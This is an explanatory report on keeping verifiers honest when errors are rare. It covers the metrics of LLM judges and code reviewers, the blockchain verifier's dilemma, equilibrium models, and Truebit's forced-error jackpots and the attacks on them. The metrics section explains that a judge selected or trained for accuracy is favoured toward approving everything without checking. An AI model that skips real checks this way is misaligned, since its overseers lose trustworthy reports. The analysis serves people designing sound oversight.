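# Keeping AI verifiers honest when most outputs they check are already correct

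## What verifiers do and how their mistakes are counted

A verifier is a party or program that checks an output and either accepts it or flags it as wrong. The generator is the party or model that produced the output. When generators are nearly always right, a verifier that approves everything without looking gives almost the same verdicts as one that checks carefully. Blockchain researchers call one version of this problem the verifier's dilemma, and some have proposed inserting errors on purpose and paying large rewards to whoever finds them. Developers who use language models to check other models' code and mathematics face a related problem, but those remedies were designed for different kinds of verifiers.

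### Two settings

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain without a central authority. Ethereum is a blockchain that also runs programs. Every participating computer repeats each computation, which makes the results trustworthy but leaves the network with little capacity. To save capacity, one party can compute a result outside the network while others are paid to recheck it. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes Truebit, a system built on this principle. Anyone can anonymously post a task, solve one or verify a solution. A verifier who reports an error becomes a challenger, and the Ethereum network settles the dispute by narrowing it to a small piece of the computation.

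A common arrangement today is the optimistic rollup, a secondary network that processes transactions off the main chain and posts claims about the results. Other parties usually have a week to dispute a claim, and one honest checker is enough to defeat a false one. The two largest rollups, Base and Arbitrum, let anyone check claims. But *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that checkers are not paid as long as every claim is correct. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) also observes that a checker who finds nothing wrong posts nothing, so silence doesn't show whether anyone checked.

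In the other setting, a large language model (LLM) judges a model's work. The LLM judge can supply the reward in training. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to grade mathematical proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). It then used that grade as the reward for training a proof generator.

A judge can also choose among candidate solutions. For the hardest competition problems, the same team kept a pool of proofs, graded each one 64 times, refined the best, and stopped early if a proof passed all 64 gradings. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to pick among attempts at the coding tasks in Terminal-Bench V2 and reached a success rate of 86.5%. A perfect selector, given all the attempts on the benchmark's public leaderboard, would have reached 98.9%.

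The third use is approving work before it goes live. At OpenAI, an LLM reviewer reads every pull request (a proposed change to the company's code). By October 2025, it was also handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025).

A blockchain verifier reruns a fixed computation and compares the answers, so it will almost never be mistaken if it does the work, and the open question is whether it does. An LLM judge, by contrast, can check a proof line by line and still accept a flawed proof or reject a correct one, so its mistakes need counting before anyone can say what they show about its effort.

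### The basic measures

Suppose a judge checks 10,000 outputs and 2% of them are wrong. That share is the error rate, written p. The judge flags 80% of the wrong outputs (its recall) and 5% of the correct ones (its false-alarm rate).

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Correct outputs | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

The judge catches 160 errors, misses 40 and raises 490 false alarms. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 160 out of 650, or about a quarter. Precision is low even though the judge is fairly good, because there are 49 correct outputs for every wrong one. Wrongly flagging just 5% of the correct outputs therefore produces more flags than catching 80% of the errors.

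Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right:

accuracy = p × recall + (1 − p) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

For the careful judge this comes to 94.7%. A judge that approves everything is right about all 9,800 correct outputs and scores 98%.

A missed error and a false alarm lower accuracy by the same amount. Compared with blanket approval, checking gains 160 correct verdicts and loses 490. Flags raise accuracy only when more than half of them are right, which for this judge requires an error rate above roughly 5.9%. At an error rate of 2%, a judge with 80% recall would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.6% to match the accuracy of blanket approval. An operator who selects judges by accuracy, or trains one with a reward for correct verdicts, therefore favours blanket approval even if checking uses no resources. In the verifier's dilemma, the resources that checking uses are a further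 reason to skip it.

Shao and colleagues trained their grader with a reward of this kind, which depended partly on how close its grade came to an expert's. If 98% of the training proofs had deserved full marks, a grader that always gave a 1 would have received at least 98% of that part of the reward. Their proofs came from a model that was prone to errors, so this shortcut would have earned less.

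The same thing happens with real judges. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compared two judges on 1,000 labelled examples, 8.3% of which were safety violations. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and had a false-alarm rate of 15%, while the second caught 57% and had a false-alarm rate of 8%. The second judge had the higher accuracy, at 90% compared with 85%. A judge that flagged nothing would have scored higher than both, at 91.7%.

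Collot and colleagues recommend Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate, or equivalently balanced accuracy, which rescales J to run from 0 to 1. The careful judge has a J of 0.75, and the judge that approves everything has a J of zero. J does not change with the error rate, so it is a sound way to compare judges, but for the same reason an operator cannot use it to decide whether the flags are worth reading. If only one output in a thousand were wrong, the careful judge's J would still be 0.75, but fewer than 2% of its flags would be right.

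Trębacz and colleagues decide whether a flag is worth raising by comparing the chance that the finding is correct, times the cost it saves, with the cost of having a person verify it plus the expected damage from a false alarm. In the 10,000-output example, there are about three false alarms for every error caught. Leaving aside the cost of verification, the careful judge is worth having if a caught error saves more than about three times what a false alarm costs. Catching a security hole easily saves that much, but catching a misspelled comment probably doesn't.

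All these figures also assume that someone knows which outputs are really wrong. When errors are rare, labelling mistakes matter a great deal. If 1% of the 9,800 outputs labelled correct were faulty, there would be 98 hidden errors in addition to the 200 known ones.

### Threshold and discrimination

A judge's threshold is how sure it must be of an error before it flags an output. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-alarm rate. Discrimination is how well the judge tells wrong outputs from right ones, whatever the threshold. A common measure is the AUROC, which *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

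A judge that approves everything has its threshold at the extreme, so its verdicts don't show whether it can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones very well or not at all. A remedy that changes the judge's incentives could move the threshold without improving that ability.

Prompts can have much the same effect. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six LLM reviewers on programs with audited labels. With a plain prompt that asked only for a verdict, they rejected 10.6% of correct programs and accepted 1.0% of faulty ones. With the fullest prompt, they rejected 16.0% of correct programs and accepted 0.8% of faulty ones. The fullest prompt caused many more false alarms and caught hardly any more faults, so it seems mostly to have lowered the threshold for rejecting a program. These reviewers have far better recall than the judge in the example. Yet if 2%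 of programs were faulty, only about 16% of their flags would be right under the plain prompt, and about 11% under the fullest one.

A verifier can also seem worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when only the generator's output has shifted. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, tested 19 reward models, which are models trained to score answers, on a mathematics benchmark. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed wrong answers from a stronger generator more often than wrong answers from a weaker one. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still did so, which is what chance would give, because the original difference came from the stronger generator's answers scoring higher overall.

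The right threshold depends on how the verifier is used. Trębacz and colleagues accept an over-sensitive check in training, where the aim is to catch as many mistakes as possible. For the reviewer that engineers see, they give up some recall for fewer false alarms, reasoning that people stop using a noisy tool.

### Verifier gain

The benefit of a check also depends on how good the generator already is. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures this with "verifier gain", the share of accepted outputs that are correct minus the share of all outputs that are correct. (The paper calls the first share "precision" because it counts acceptances where this report counts flags.) Verifier gain estimates the improvement from drawing new outputs until the verifier accepts one. Across 144 pairs of generator and verifier, the estimate tracked the actual improvement more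 closely with ten attempts than with three.

In the 10,000-output example, the judge accepts 9,350 outputs, of which 9,310 (99.6%) are correct. Without the judge, 98% of the generator's outputs are correct, so the gain is 1.6 percentage points. In the next table, the judge stays the same and only the generator's error rate changes.

| Error rate | Precision of flags | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy of approving everything | Verifier gain (points) |
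|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 95.0% | 99.9% | 0.08 |
| 2% | 24.6% | 94.7% | 98.0% | 1.6 |
| 16.7% | 76.2% | 92.5% | 83.3% | 12.7 |
| 50% | 94.1% | 87.5% | 50.0% | 32.6 |

Even a perfect verifier can gain no more than the error rate, which is two points when 2% of outputs are wrong. The careful judge gains most of that, and it cuts the share of errors among accepted outputs from 2% to about 0.4%. Accuracy does not show this improvement at all.

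The 16.7% row comes from real code. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) reports that a stricter set of checks rejected 1,162 of the 6,973 patches to the web framework Django that had passed their tests. Work that has passed one check can still contain many errors, so an operator should measure the error rate before concluding that a judge has little to find.

Verifier gain assumes that the generator can try again after a rejection. For a limit of N attempts, Iyengar gives the chance of delivering a correct answer as (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where a is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all. If every task in the example were equally hard, a would be 0.931 and s would be 0.935. The system would then deliver a correct answer 93.1% of the time with one attempt, compared with 98% with no judge, and 99.2% of the time with two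 attempts. Iyengar also found a loss on real software tasks, where filtering a single attempt through an LLM verifier lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

The table also overstates the judge's performance, because it holds recall fixed while the generator improves. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's answers and found that better generators make errors that are harder to spot. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from a small Llama model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Their case studies suggest this is because strong models carry an early mistake through a consistent argument, while weak ones contradict themselves. With a fixed verifier, the gain from verification was largest for weak-to-medium generators.

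Across 37 models and nine benchmarks, Lu and colleagues found that gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when the verifier came from a different model family. These experiments used open models of up to 72 billion parameters, and Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-4o, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the best judges of late 2026.

If recall in the 10,000-output example fell to 17%, with the false-alarm rate still at 5%, the judge would catch 34 errors and miss 166. About one flag in fifteen would mark a real error, and the verifier gain would drop from 1.6 points to a quarter of a point. An operator looking only at the flags would hardly notice the change, since their number would fall only from 650 to 524.

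## The verifier's dilemma and its premises

So far, we have treated a verifier's recall as a fixed number. The verifier's dilemma arises when a verifier could find errors but has a reason to stop looking for them. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) named the problem in *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer*, a paper about Ethereum.

Ethereum then relied on mining, in which computers called miners race to solve a puzzle. The winner adds the next block (a batch of transactions) to the chain and earns new coins and fees. The rules require the other miners to check the block by rerunning every program in it before they build on it, but they earn nothing for checking.

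A miner who checks a block starts work on the next one later than a miner who skips the check. But if the block is invalid, the miners who did check will reject it and everything built on it, and the miner who skipped loses any reward earned by building on it. Jain, Saxena and colleagues (2016) point out in *How to verify computation with a rational network* that the better choice depends on what the other miners do, which no miner knows in advance. Luu and colleagues concluded that rational miners have good reason to accept blocks without validating them.

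Later papers applied the argument to verifiers who earn a reward only when they find an error, as in Truebit and the rollups. In that form it has four premises:

1. Checking an output costs the verifier something.
2. Generators rarely cheat, because they expect verifiers to catch them.
3. Verifiers do whatever earns them the most.
4. Only a found error shows that a check took place.

If all four premises hold, checks that deter cheating also remove the verifier's reason to keep checking. With almost no errors left to find, a verifier that approves everything avoids the work of checking and gives up almost nothing. But once verifiers stop checking, generators can cheat without being caught and have no reason to stay honest.

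### Why both sides cannot stay honest

*It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) turns this argument into a theorem. The theorem assumes that verifiers report only "success" or "fail", that an honest output always passes an honest check, and that an honest check always costs something. Under these conditions, no system of rewards and penalties has a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium in which the generator and the verifiers are all honest. In a Nash equilibrium, no party can do better by changing only its own behaviour, and "pure-strategy" means that each party always acts the same way instead of choosing at random.

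Suppose such an equilibrium existed. Because the generator is honest, an honest check always leads to a report of "success". A verifier that reports "success" without checking receives the same payment and saves the cost of the check. It would therefore stop checking, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

The proof does not depend on the size of the payments, because even a million-dollar reward for catching an error has no effect on a verifier who is certain there are no errors. To avoid the theorem's conclusion, a designer has to break one of its conditions or make sure that some outputs are wrong. The designer can, for example, force errors or require verifiers to post results they could know only by doing the work.

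A verifier has the same incentive to skip checks when errors are rare enough as when it is certain there are none. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers a network where one party trains a neural network for pay and verifiers rerun some stages of the training. It compares the most a verifier can earn by finding a cheat with what it earns on average by approving the work. If the difference between these payments is 100 and a check costs 1, skipping is the best choice whenever fewer than 1% of outputs are dishonest. A larger reward lowers this cut-off, but any fixed reward leaves some level of cheating that is too rare to be worth looking for. In the paper's experiments, verifiers sometimes had an incentive to check fewer stages than the rules required even when a substantial share of trainers cheated.

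### A game between generator and verifier

The theorem rules out complete honesty on both sides, but it doesn't establish how much cheating to expect. Mamageishvili and Felten work this out with a game between one generator and one verifier. The generator puts up a bond of R and makes a claim, which costs the verifier C to check. If the verifier finds that the claim is false, it collects R. If a false claim goes undetected, the generator gains U, which could be all the money held in the system, and the verifier loses L, such as its own stake.

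Each cell below gives the verifier's payoff first and the generator's second.

| | Generator cheats | Generator is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier checks | R − C, −R | −C, 0 |
| Verifier doesn't check | −L, U | 0, 0 |

In every cell, one side would do better by changing its behaviour. When the generator is honest, the verifier saves C by not checking. When the verifier doesn't check, the generator gains U by cheating. When the generator cheats, the verifier does better by checking, as long as C is less than R + L. When the verifier checks, the generator does better by being honest.

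The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning each side chooses between its two options at random, with fixed probabilities. Each side's probabilities must make the other's options equally good, or the other would always take the better one.

Let p be the chance that the generator cheats, which is also the error rate in this game. Checking earns the verifier pR − C on average, and not checking earns it −pL. The two are equal when

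p = C / (R + L)

Let a be the chance that the verifier checks. Honesty earns the generator nothing, while cheating earns it (1 − a)U − aR on average. That comes to zero when

a = U / (R + U)

Cheating goes undetected when the generator cheats and the verifier doesn't check:

p(1 − a) = CR / ((R + L)(R + U))

The table shows what happens as the reward grows, assuming that a check costs 1, a successful cheat earns the generator 50, and the verifier loses nothing by missing an error (C = 1, U = 50, L = 0).

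| Reward (R) | Generator cheats | Verifier checks | Undetected cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 83% | 1.67% |
| 100 | 1% | 33% | 0.67% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 4.8% | 0.095% |

Raising the reward from 100 to 1,000 cuts undetected cheating to about a seventh of what it was. It also cuts the share of claims that are checked from a third to less than one in twenty.

### Why a larger reward buys less checking

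Checking drops as the reward rises because, in this game, the verifier's reward is also the generator's fine. A generator facing a fine of 1,000 needs much less supervision to stay honest than one facing a fine of 100. A larger reward would make the verifier check more if the generator kept cheating at the same rate, but the generator cheats less, so the reward becomes harder to win. At a reward of 100, a check has a 1% chance of finding a cheat, and at a reward of 1,000, the chance is 0.1%. In both cases a check earns 1 on average, which exactly covers its cost.

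The larger reward makes the system safer, but only by deterring the generator from cheating. When the generator does cheat, the verifier is less likely to catch it. The verifier misses 67% of cheats when the reward is 100 and 95% when it is 1,000.

If the operator itself paid the verifier a reward of 1,000 and kept the generator's fine at 100, the verifier would still check 33% of claims, because in this game that rate depends only on the fine and the gain from cheating. The generator would cheat 0.1% of the time, and undetected cheating would fall to 0.067%.

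The result depends on the generator adjusting its behaviour to how closely it is watched. Suppose instead that the generator makes accidental mistakes in 0.5% of its outputs, whatever the verifier does. With a reward of 100, a check earns 0.5 on average and costs 1, so the verifier never checks. With a reward of 1,000, a check earns 5 on average, so the verifier always checks. Mamageishvili and Felten similarly point out that if the designer deliberately posts false claims at a rate above C/(R + L), the verifier does best to check every time.

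When the verifier also has something to lose, a larger reward can increase undetected cheating. Mamageishvili and Felten show that undetected cheating peaks when R equals the square root of U × L. If the verifier in the example above loses 2 for each missed error, the peak is at a reward of 10. Raising the reward from 2 to 10 increases undetected cheating from 0.96% to 1.39%, because the generator cheats less often (8.3% of the time instead of 25%) but the verifier misses a much larger share of the cheats (16.7% instead of 3.8%). Above 10, undetected cheating falls, reaching 0.65% at a reward of 100.

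### Objections to the premises

One objection is that checks often take so little work that nobody would bother to skip them. Zhao and colleagues concede in *It Takes Two* that this may hold for Bitcoin and Ethereum as first conceived, where checking a block was easy. Miners might then behave honestly even if skipping would earn them slightly more. Jain and colleagues build their system on a similar assumption, that most participants will do a check without pay if the work stays below some small threshold, and they break disputes into steps small enough to stay below it.

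The game also shows that cheap checks limit the expected loss from undetected cheating. With one generator and one verifier, that loss is always less than the cost of one check. Mamageishvili and Felten give figures they consider realistic for a rollup: a check costs $1, the system holds $1 billion, the generator posts a bond of $1 million and the verifier stakes $100,000. The generator then cheats on about nine claims in ten million, and about one claim in a billion is false and goes undetected. The expected loss is about 91 cents per claim. This average is less reassuring than it sounds, because the loss would come as a single theft of $1 billion.

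Some checks, however, take considerable work. *It Takes Two* points to networks that run complex programs or train machine-learning models, where a verifier may have to repeat much of the original computation. A proof or a large code change can also take a lot of effort to check properly.

Another objection is that some people check without expecting to profit. For a rollup, a single volunteer who checked every claim would be enough. Mamageishvili and Felten expect real systems to be more secure than their formulas suggest, because some participants are altruistic or care about their reputation. In 2016, Jain and colleagues offered a version of their system that relied on at least one participant able and willing to check a whole solution and report any mistakes. Teutsch co-wrote that paper, but a year later Teutsch and Reitwießner called the assumption unrealistic. They thought that someone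 who loyally donates computing time most likely doesn't exist in a large public system.

Volunteers who check only occasionally replace paid checking instead of adding to it. In the example with a reward of 100, the generator is indifferent between cheating and honesty when its chance of getting caught is 33%. If a volunteer checks a fifth of all claims, the paid verifier can cut its own checking from 33% to about 17%, and the overall chance of detection stays at 33%. To stop the cheating, the volunteer would have to check more than a third of the claims.

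People with money in a system also have their own reason to check it. Teutsch and Reitwießner considered letting each party with an interest in a result bring a verifier it trusted. They thought this would be enough for some applications but not for a general system, because people may later rely on a result they had no chance to challenge at the time.

In the two-player game, raising the verifier's own stake, L, unexpectedly makes the generator cheat less without making the verifier check more. If the reward is 100 and L rises from 0 to 100, the generator's cheating rate falls from 1% to 0.5%. The verifier still checks 33% of claims because L doesn't appear in the formula for the checking rate. Raising the reward improves security in the same way.

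A stake also gives each verifier much less reason to check when many verifiers share the job. If one check protects everybody, a verifier's stake is at risk only when all the others skip. Mamageishvili and Felten extend their rollup example to 12 verifiers, who each check about 44% of claims. The chance that the other 11 all skip the same claim is about 0.2%, so a stake of $100,000 adds only about $180 to what a verifier expects to gain by checking a false claim.

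Adding verifiers doesn't make detection more likely either. With 12 verifiers, each relies on the others to check, so the chance that at least one does is 99.9%, the same as with a single verifier. The verifiers also share the reward, so each has less reason to check, and in equilibrium the generator cheats nearly six times as often. Mamageishvili and Felten therefore recommend using as few verifiers as possible, while allowing for some to be offline.

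Letting outsiders check claims may not help much. Suppose an outsider with no stake can collect the reward whenever the regular verifier misses a false claim. With a reward of 100, the generator cheats 1% of the time and the regular verifier misses 67% of those cheats. The outsider would earn about 0.67 per check on average, but each check costs 1. An outsider who is allowed to check may therefore have no reason to, which matters for rollups that let anyone dispute a claim.

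### Skipped checks in practice

Bitcoin miners skipped checks on a large scale in July 2015. The network was adopting a stricter rule on signature format, which miners would enforce once 950 of the last 1,000 blocks signalled support. The chain reached that threshold early on 4 July, and soon afterwards a small miner that hadn't upgraded produced an invalid block.

Miners with roughly half of the network's computing power were building on new blocks without fully checking them, even though they had signalled they would enforce the new rule. The invalid branch grew to six blocks, and the fork lasted an hour and forty minutes. A second fork began the next day and reached three blocks. Large miners lost more than $50,000 in income.

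Bitcoin Wiki's *July 2015 chain forks* lists the miners behind each invalid block. The mining group F2Pool produced four of the five blocks that followed the first one on 4 July, and AntPool produced the other. None of the five contained any ordinary transactions, as one would expect from miners who hadn't read the previous block, because they couldn't safely add new transactions without knowing which ones it contained.

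Todd (2015), a Bitcoin developer, explained the motive on the developers' mailing list the same day. Some miners had modified their software to build on a block before it had fully arrived. This saved a few seconds to tens of seconds, which made a big difference to their income because profit margins were so thin. In Todd's view, the new rule only happened to expose the practice, and any invalid block would have done the same.

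The episode is good evidence that miners will skip checks for profit, and it weakens the objection that checks are safe when they take little computing. A few seconds matter in a race, so even a quick check can put a miner at a disadvantage. But part of the delay came from waiting for blocks to arrive, not from checking them. The failure was also only partial, since enough miners did check for the network to recover and for the others to lose money. According to Truebit, the company Teutsch founded, one reviewer of Luu and colleagues' paper had recommended a "strong reject", but the fork persuaded the reviewers that the problem was real.

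The best-known evidence for Ethereum comes from models of what miners could earn. Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma*, argued that observing the live network could not resolve the question. They timed about 324,000 real contract transactions and used the timings to simulate miners who did and didn't check.

In one worked example, ten miners have equal computing power, a new block appears every 12 seconds, and each block takes 3.18 seconds to check. If all ten check, each earns 10% of the rewards. If one stops checking, it can start on the next block while the others are still checking the latest one, and its share rises to about 12.2%, a 22% increase in income.

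The gain depends heavily on how long a check takes. If checking took a tenth as long, the gain would be only about 2.4% by the same formula. Alharby and colleagues judged the effect on Ethereum to be small at the time, but expected it to grow as blocks became larger. They also looked at ways to speed up checking. If miners could check transactions on four processors at once, and 40% of the transactions still had to run one after another, the gain from skipping would fall from 22% to about 12%.

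*It Takes Two* (Zhao and colleagues) cites this study and a later one by Smuseva and colleagues (2022) as showing that Ethereum's verifiers often have an incentive not to check. An incentive is weaker evidence of skipped checks than the July 2015 blocks, which show what miners actually did. The 22% figure also no longer applies to Ethereum, which abandoned mining in 2022.

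## Forced errors, jackpots and deposits in Truebit

To address the verifier's dilemma, Truebit occasionally requires a generator to submit a wrong answer, without telling the verifiers, and pays a large reward to those who catch it. Teutsch and Reitwießner credit the idea to the Ethereum researchers Vitalik Buterin and Vlad Zamfir.

Two simpler schemes don't work. If verifiers earn a fee for every check, they can collect it without looking at the answer, however large the fee is. A bounty paid only for errors found, like the ones software companies offer for bugs, won't attract verifiers who expect to find no errors.

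Truebit therefore offers a bounty and guarantees that there will be errors to find. Verifiers can't tell in advance which answers contain forced errors, so they have to check all the answers the same way, and they catch real errors too.

### The protocol step by step

Generators and verifiers both put up deposits before they take part. Each generator picks a secret random number and publishes its hash, a short value that anyone can compute from the number but that doesn't reveal it. The generator can't switch to a different number later, because the hash wouldn't match.

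1. A customer posts a task, along with a fee for the generator and a tax that goes into a jackpot fund. A lottery picks one generator.
2. The generator computes the correct answer and also makes up a wrong one. It publishes a hash of each.
3. Ethereum's next block appears. The generator combines the hash of that block with its secret number. For about one task in a thousand, the result falls below a set value, and the generator must put forward the wrong answer. Otherwise it must put forward the correct one.
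4. Verifiers compute the answer themselves and compare its hash with the one the generator put forward. Those who find a mismatch submit a challenge in sealed form, so that nobody can copy it.
5. After the deadline, the verifiers unseal their challenges and the generator reveals its secret number, which shows whether the protocol had ordered an error.

If nobody has challenged a correct answer, the generator reveals it in full and collects the fee.

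If verifiers challenged a forced error, the generator must reveal its other answer, which verifiers can also dispute. If that answer stands, the challengers share the jackpot and the customer receives a correct result after a longer wait.

If there was a challenge and the error was not forced, the generator and the challenger enter a dispute procedure. The generator posts hashes of the computer's state at evenly spaced points in the computation. The challenger names the first one it disagrees with, and they repeat the process on the stretch just before that point. With ten points per round, they can narrow a computation of a trillion steps to a single step in 12 rounds. Ethereum then runs that step to determine the winner. The loser forfeits its deposit. If the generator loses, the customer gets a refund. If the challenger loses, half of its deposit goes to the generator and half to the jackpot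 fund.

The order of the steps keeps forced errors unpredictable. The block hash in step 3 doesn't exist when the customer posts the task or when the generator commits to its two answers, so neither can pick out tasks that will have a forced error. Verifiers can see the block hash but not the secret number, so they learn whether an error was forced only after deciding whether to challenge. They also see only a hash of the wrong answer, so that answer can be any random value and doesn't have to be a plausible mistake.

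For the same reason, Truebit doesn't let a customer hire two generators for one task. If one of them had to submit a forced error, anyone could see that the two answers differed and challenge both without checking either. The challenger would lose one deposit and win a jackpot.

### How large the jackpot must be

In the two-player game, checking and skipping were equally good at an error rate of C/(R + L), where C is the cost of a check, R the reward for catching an error and L the loss from missing one. If f is the share of tasks with a forced error, checking is therefore the better choice when

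f × (R + L) > C

A Truebit verifier loses nothing by missing an error, so L is zero and the reward must be more than C/f. With one forced error per thousand tasks, a check that costs $1 needs a jackpot of more than $1,000. (Teutsch and Reitwießner write that the jackpot should be at least fair pay for the task "times the forced error rate", but that would come to a tenth of a cent. They must mean divided by the rate.)

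A $1,000 jackpot pays a verifier $1 per check on average, the same as a $1 fee. Forced errors therefore don't make checking cheaper for whoever pays for it, but they do mean that a verifier who approves everything earns nothing.

The fixed rate of forced errors also avoids the paradox in the two-player game, where a larger reward led to less checking because the generator responded by cheating less. In Truebit, the protocol keeps the rate at one in a thousand however large the jackpot is. With a $10,000 jackpot, a check that costs $1 pays $10 on average.

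A generator couldn't credibly promise on its own to make errors at a fixed rate. Mamageishvili and Felten point out that keeping the promise would mean paying a fine for every error caught. With a fine of $1,000 and one error per thousand claims, the generator could save an average of $1 per claim by submitting only correct answers. Truebit solves this by reversing the incentives during a forced error, so that the generator gains by submitting the wrong answer and loses by submitting the correct one.

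### Sharing the jackpot

Several verifiers may catch the same forced error. If they split a fixed jackpot, each could increase its share by challenging under several names. Truebit therefore halves the total payout with each extra challenger, so k challengers share J/2^(k−1), where J is the jackpot for a single challenger.

Suppose J is $4,000 and two verifiers challenge. They split $2,000 and get $1,000 each. If one of them adds a false identity, the total falls to $1,000 and its two identities collect two thirds of that, or $667. With a fixed jackpot, the same trick would raise its income from $2,000 to $2,667.

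Teutsch and Reitwießner are inconsistent about this rule. When they describe the protocol, they pay each challenger J/2^(k−1), but when they analyze false identities, they treat that amount as the total for all challengers. Only the second version makes a single extra identity unprofitable, since under the first, two identities would collect as much as one. Teutsch, Mäkelä and Bakshi (2019), in *Bootstrapping a stable computation token*, also halve the total and split it evenly.

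The table shows what each challenger earns if J is $4,000 and one task in a thousand has a forced error.

| Challengers | Total payout | Each receives | Average income per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4.00 |
| 2 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1.00 |
| 3 | $1,000 | $333 | $0.33 |
| 4 | $500 | $125 | $0.13 |

The generator is normally one of the challengers, because it knows when its own error was forced and the protocol lets it claim a share of the jackpot in place of its fee. A lone independent verifier is then the second challenger and receives a quarter of J. For a $1 check, J has to be over $4,000 instead of $1,000, and if a second independent verifier joined, both verifiers would lose money.

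Attracting more verifiers requires a much larger J. For six independent verifiers and the generator to receive $1,000 each, J would have to be $448,000, even though the seven would share only $7,000. If five of the six verifiers skipped that task, the remaining one would collect $112,000.

The jackpot also rises in proportion to the difficulty of the task. If every task had the same jackpot, verifiers would check the easy ones and ignore the hard ones.

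### Who pays

Customers fund the jackpots through the verification tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 500% to 5,000% of the computation's cost. A customer with a $1 task would pay $6 to $51 in total. With one forced error per thousand such tasks, the tax would raise $5,000 to $50,000 for each forced error, part of which would cover the work done by Ethereum.

If one independent verifier and the generator share a jackpot, the payout in the example above is only $2,000. The tax is higher because the designers couldn't predict how many verifiers would join, and because verifiers might want more money per unit of computing than generators, whose income is steady. *Arbitrum* (Kalodner, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a competing system, counts the tax as a weakness. Truebit is cheaper than having every computer on Ethereum repeat the work, but the cost still grows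 in proportion to the size of the computation.

The tax has to accumulate before it can pay for a jackpot, so the original design also needs a donor to start the fund. The design limits any single payout to a third of the fund. Teutsch and colleagues warn that if the fund or the value of Truebit's currency fell, the jackpots might become too small for the largest tasks. Applications that depended on those tasks would then stop working, which would push the currency down further. They propose creating new currency for each reward instead of drawing on a fund.

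### False challenges and self-challenges

A verifier could try to win jackpots by challenging every answer without checking any. With a jackpot of $1,000, this would earn it about $1 per task on average, but it would lose its deposit on 999 tasks out of a thousand, so any deposit above roughly $1 makes the strategy unprofitable. Truebit requires deposits to exceed the expected jackpot for the task plus the cost of a dispute. This rule also stops generators from submitting wrong answers to every task and waiting for the occasional forced error.

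A generator might also submit a wrong answer without being told to, then challenge it under another name. It would lose its whole deposit and recover at most half of it, the most the protocol ever pays to challengers.

Teutsch and Reitwießner want the generator to challenge itself when the error is forced. The miners who created Ethereum's blocks at the time could influence the random draw by throwing away a block and losing its reward. But only the generator could tell them which blocks would lead to a forced error, and a generator that hopes to win a jackpot has no reason to help them avoid forced errors.

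Outsiders found several flaws in the first version of the protocol. Zack Lawrence noticed that a generator could publish its secret number early. Verifiers would then know that no error was forced and might not check, so the generator could get a false answer accepted. In the revised protocol, anyone who reports an early disclosure receives half the generator's deposit. The protocol destroys the other half and picks a new generator.

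Clément Lesaege described an attack in which a generator pays miners to throw away blocks until one produces a forced error. This could drain the jackpot fund when jackpots are large compared with the block reward. The penalty for early disclosure also discourages this attack, because the generator has to share its secret number with the miners, and any of them could report it.

Sina Habibian and Harley Swick found a way to pass off a false answer during a forced error. The generator prepares two wrong answers instead of one. Verifiers catch the first and win the jackpot, but they have little reason to check its replacement, since there is no second jackpot. In the revised protocol, verifiers must say whether they are challenging one answer, the other or both before they know which one the generator has put forward. A verifier who wants the jackpot therefore has to judge both answers.

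### Driving other verifiers away

Some attackers may be willing to lose money to get a false answer accepted. Teutsch and Reitwießner describe one who first works as an ordinary verifier. When a forced error comes up, the attacker challenges it a hundred times under different names, which reduces the jackpot to almost nothing. Other verifiers conclude that checking doesn't pay and leave. The attacker then posts a task and gives a false answer, which no one challenges.

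In reply, the designers propose a default strategy in which each verifier estimates its income from the tax rate, the number of tasks and the number of other verifiers with deposits, and then picks tasks at random. Suppose the tax supports six verifiers per task and the attacker controls a sixth of them. An average of five others remain for each task, and the chance that all of them miss the false answer is less than 1%. This calculation assumes that verifiers keep working after their jackpots disappear. A verifier interested only in profit might well give more weight to the money it has received.

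The attacker may not have to carry out the plan. Teutsch and colleagues discuss a version in which the attacker publicly threatens to challenge certain tasks about 100 times whenever an error is forced. Verifiers who believe the threat will avoid those tasks.

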